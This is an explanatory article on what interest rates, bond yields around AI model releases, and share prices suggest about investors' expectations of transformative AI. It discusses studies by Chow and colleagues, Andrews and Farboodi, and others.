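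Expected growth and interest rates are related, but only weakly, since changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues also excluded cases where a growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to keep unusual episodes from distorting the results. Their evidence therefore comes from small changes in forecasts of ordinary growth, and applying it to growth of 10 or 30 percent relies on theory.

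Chow and colleagues found a similar pattern between real rates and subsequent growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In their data, the American ten-year real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade. They warn against taking this figure seriously, but it is almost identical to what surveyed economists expect.

### Bond yields around new AI models

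A second method is to measure how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The formula predicts that yields would rise if AI progress made investors expect much faster growth.

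Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a model release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had tested some of the models early.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be chance by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found a 4 percent probability of a result this extreme within three weeks either side of a release, but 13 percent within six weeks. They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier, but showed no significant change around the 13 where they moved it later.

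The result is only suggestive. It doesn't depend on any single release, but it loses statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of release dates are left out. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025, and each window runs from six weeks before a release to six weeks after it, so a typical trading day that year fell in about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, which works well only if different releases move yields in similar ways.

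The size of the effect is also hard to believe if the formula is right. With curvature of 2, each release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.5 points, or the annual probability by 2.9 points. Either change would have cut interest rates by almost 3 points. Yet three months after the last release, Halperin described the 30-year real rate as the highest in decades, so other forces would have had to push rates up by even more.

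### Why good news about AI might lower rates

Early readers took the falling yields as a sign that investors did not believe in transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". In an op-ed that October, Andrews and Farboodi wrote that investors seemed "unconvinced" that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. Their 2026 revision, however, concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, since AI news moves the prices of assets unrelated to AI, but that the direction of the move has several possible explanations.

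Interest rates could stay low even if AGI is near, because the gains from AI may go to few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models an economy where AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The formula linking growth to interest rates treats everyone as one average person, but in Maresca's model AI enriches mainly the people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept a lower return. Investors in shares earn over 20 percentage points a year more than the safe rate in the model, up from 6. If this is right, low bond yields are very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

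Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other explanations. Ricardo Caballero of MIT argues that an AI boom enriches wealthy households, who save much of what they gain and so push rates down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. The second explanation has less support, because the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

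A follow-up study by Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect closed models to concentrate profits and open models to spread the benefits, though the study does not prove it.

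Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth varies randomly from year to year, the formula gains another term, −½γ² × variance. With curvature (γ) of 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in annual growth would lower the rate by 2 points, enough to cancel the effect of one extra point of expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that changes in uncertainty explain little of the movement in rates around model releases, but uncertainty could still be lowering the overall level of rates.

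Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what people can buy. If AI only made existing goods more plentiful, people would soon value an extra dollar less. But if it also created desirable new goods, such as treatments that extend life, a rich person might value an extra dollar almost as much as before and have good reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might then stay flat despite rapid growth, though extinction risk would still raise them.

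### Other forces on interest rates

The rise in interest rates since 2022 does not show that investors expect AGI sooner. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, attributes the rise in real yields to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, according to 金融界, compared with $108 billion in the whole of 2025. The US government was expecting a deficit of about $1.9 trillion. The AI boom can therefore raise rates through borrowing to build data centres, even if lenders expect AI to be only a profitable new industry.

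Bad news about AI has also lowered yields. When AI shares fell sharply in October 2026, investors rushed to buy government bonds, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). Yields rose again in November as investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates. The formula predicts October's fall in yields if investors had become less hopeful about growth, but a rush to safety would also have lowered yields. Yields have fallen with both successful model releases and a collapse in AI shares, so a change in yields is a poor guide to what investors have learned about AI.

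Experts also disagree about whether AI would raise or lower real interest rates. Cowen predicted in a newspaper column that a true AI boom would raise them for a considerable period. The investment firm PIMCO thinks AI may lower them in the medium term, because people would save more and expect healthier public finances, even if it raises growth in the long run.

### What share prices add

High share prices for AI companies seem like a more direct sign that investors expect AGI, but they are harder to interpret than interest rates. Chow and colleagues give four reasons:

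- Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of AI can cancel out hope.
- A company that built AGI might not keep the profits, since a government could take it over or tax it heavily.
- The company that builds AGI might not have publicly traded shares.
- Faster growth raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

The last effect can outweigh the growth in profits, so news of explosive economic growth could lower the stock market as a whole. If profits grow as fast as the economy and there is no risk, a share's price divided by annual profits is 1 ÷ (r − g). Substituting the interest-rate formula gives 1 ÷ (ρ + (γ − 1)g). With impatience of 1 percent and curvature of 2, growth of 2 percent implies a price of 33 times profits, while growth of 10 percent implies only 9 times. Faster growth lowers this ratio if curvature is above 1 and has no effect if curvature is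 exactly 1. (The 2023 paper states this condition the wrong way round, although its numerical example is correct.)

Differences between companies' share prices may be more informative. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if investors expected AGI, they would pay more for companies that supply or complement it and less for companies it could replace, such as those whose main asset is a well-trained workforce. The paper found no such pattern in 2023 and took this, together with low interest rates, as evidence against early AGI. Investors have since become more alert to the possibility of AGI. In February 2026, the stock market fell after the research firm Citrini published a widely read essay that imagined AI replacing office workers by 2028. Halperin doubted the essay's economics but took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look.

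Even so, AI companies can become very valuable without transforming the economy. If they earned profits equal to 1 percent of American GDP, or about $300 billion a year, and investors paid 30 times profits, the companies would be worth $9 trillion. Those profits could come entirely from taking business from other firms. Share prices also reacted little to the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. Neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved consistently after releases that were good or bad news for AI progress.

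Companies' spending may be better evidence of their own expectations than their share prices are. Andrews and Farboodi report that *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that technology companies' heavy spending on AI implies high expected economic growth, along with great uncertainty. This can be consistent with bond prices, because a company might reasonably spend billions on a 10 percent chance of dominating a transformed economy, while the same chance would add at most about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year interest rate.
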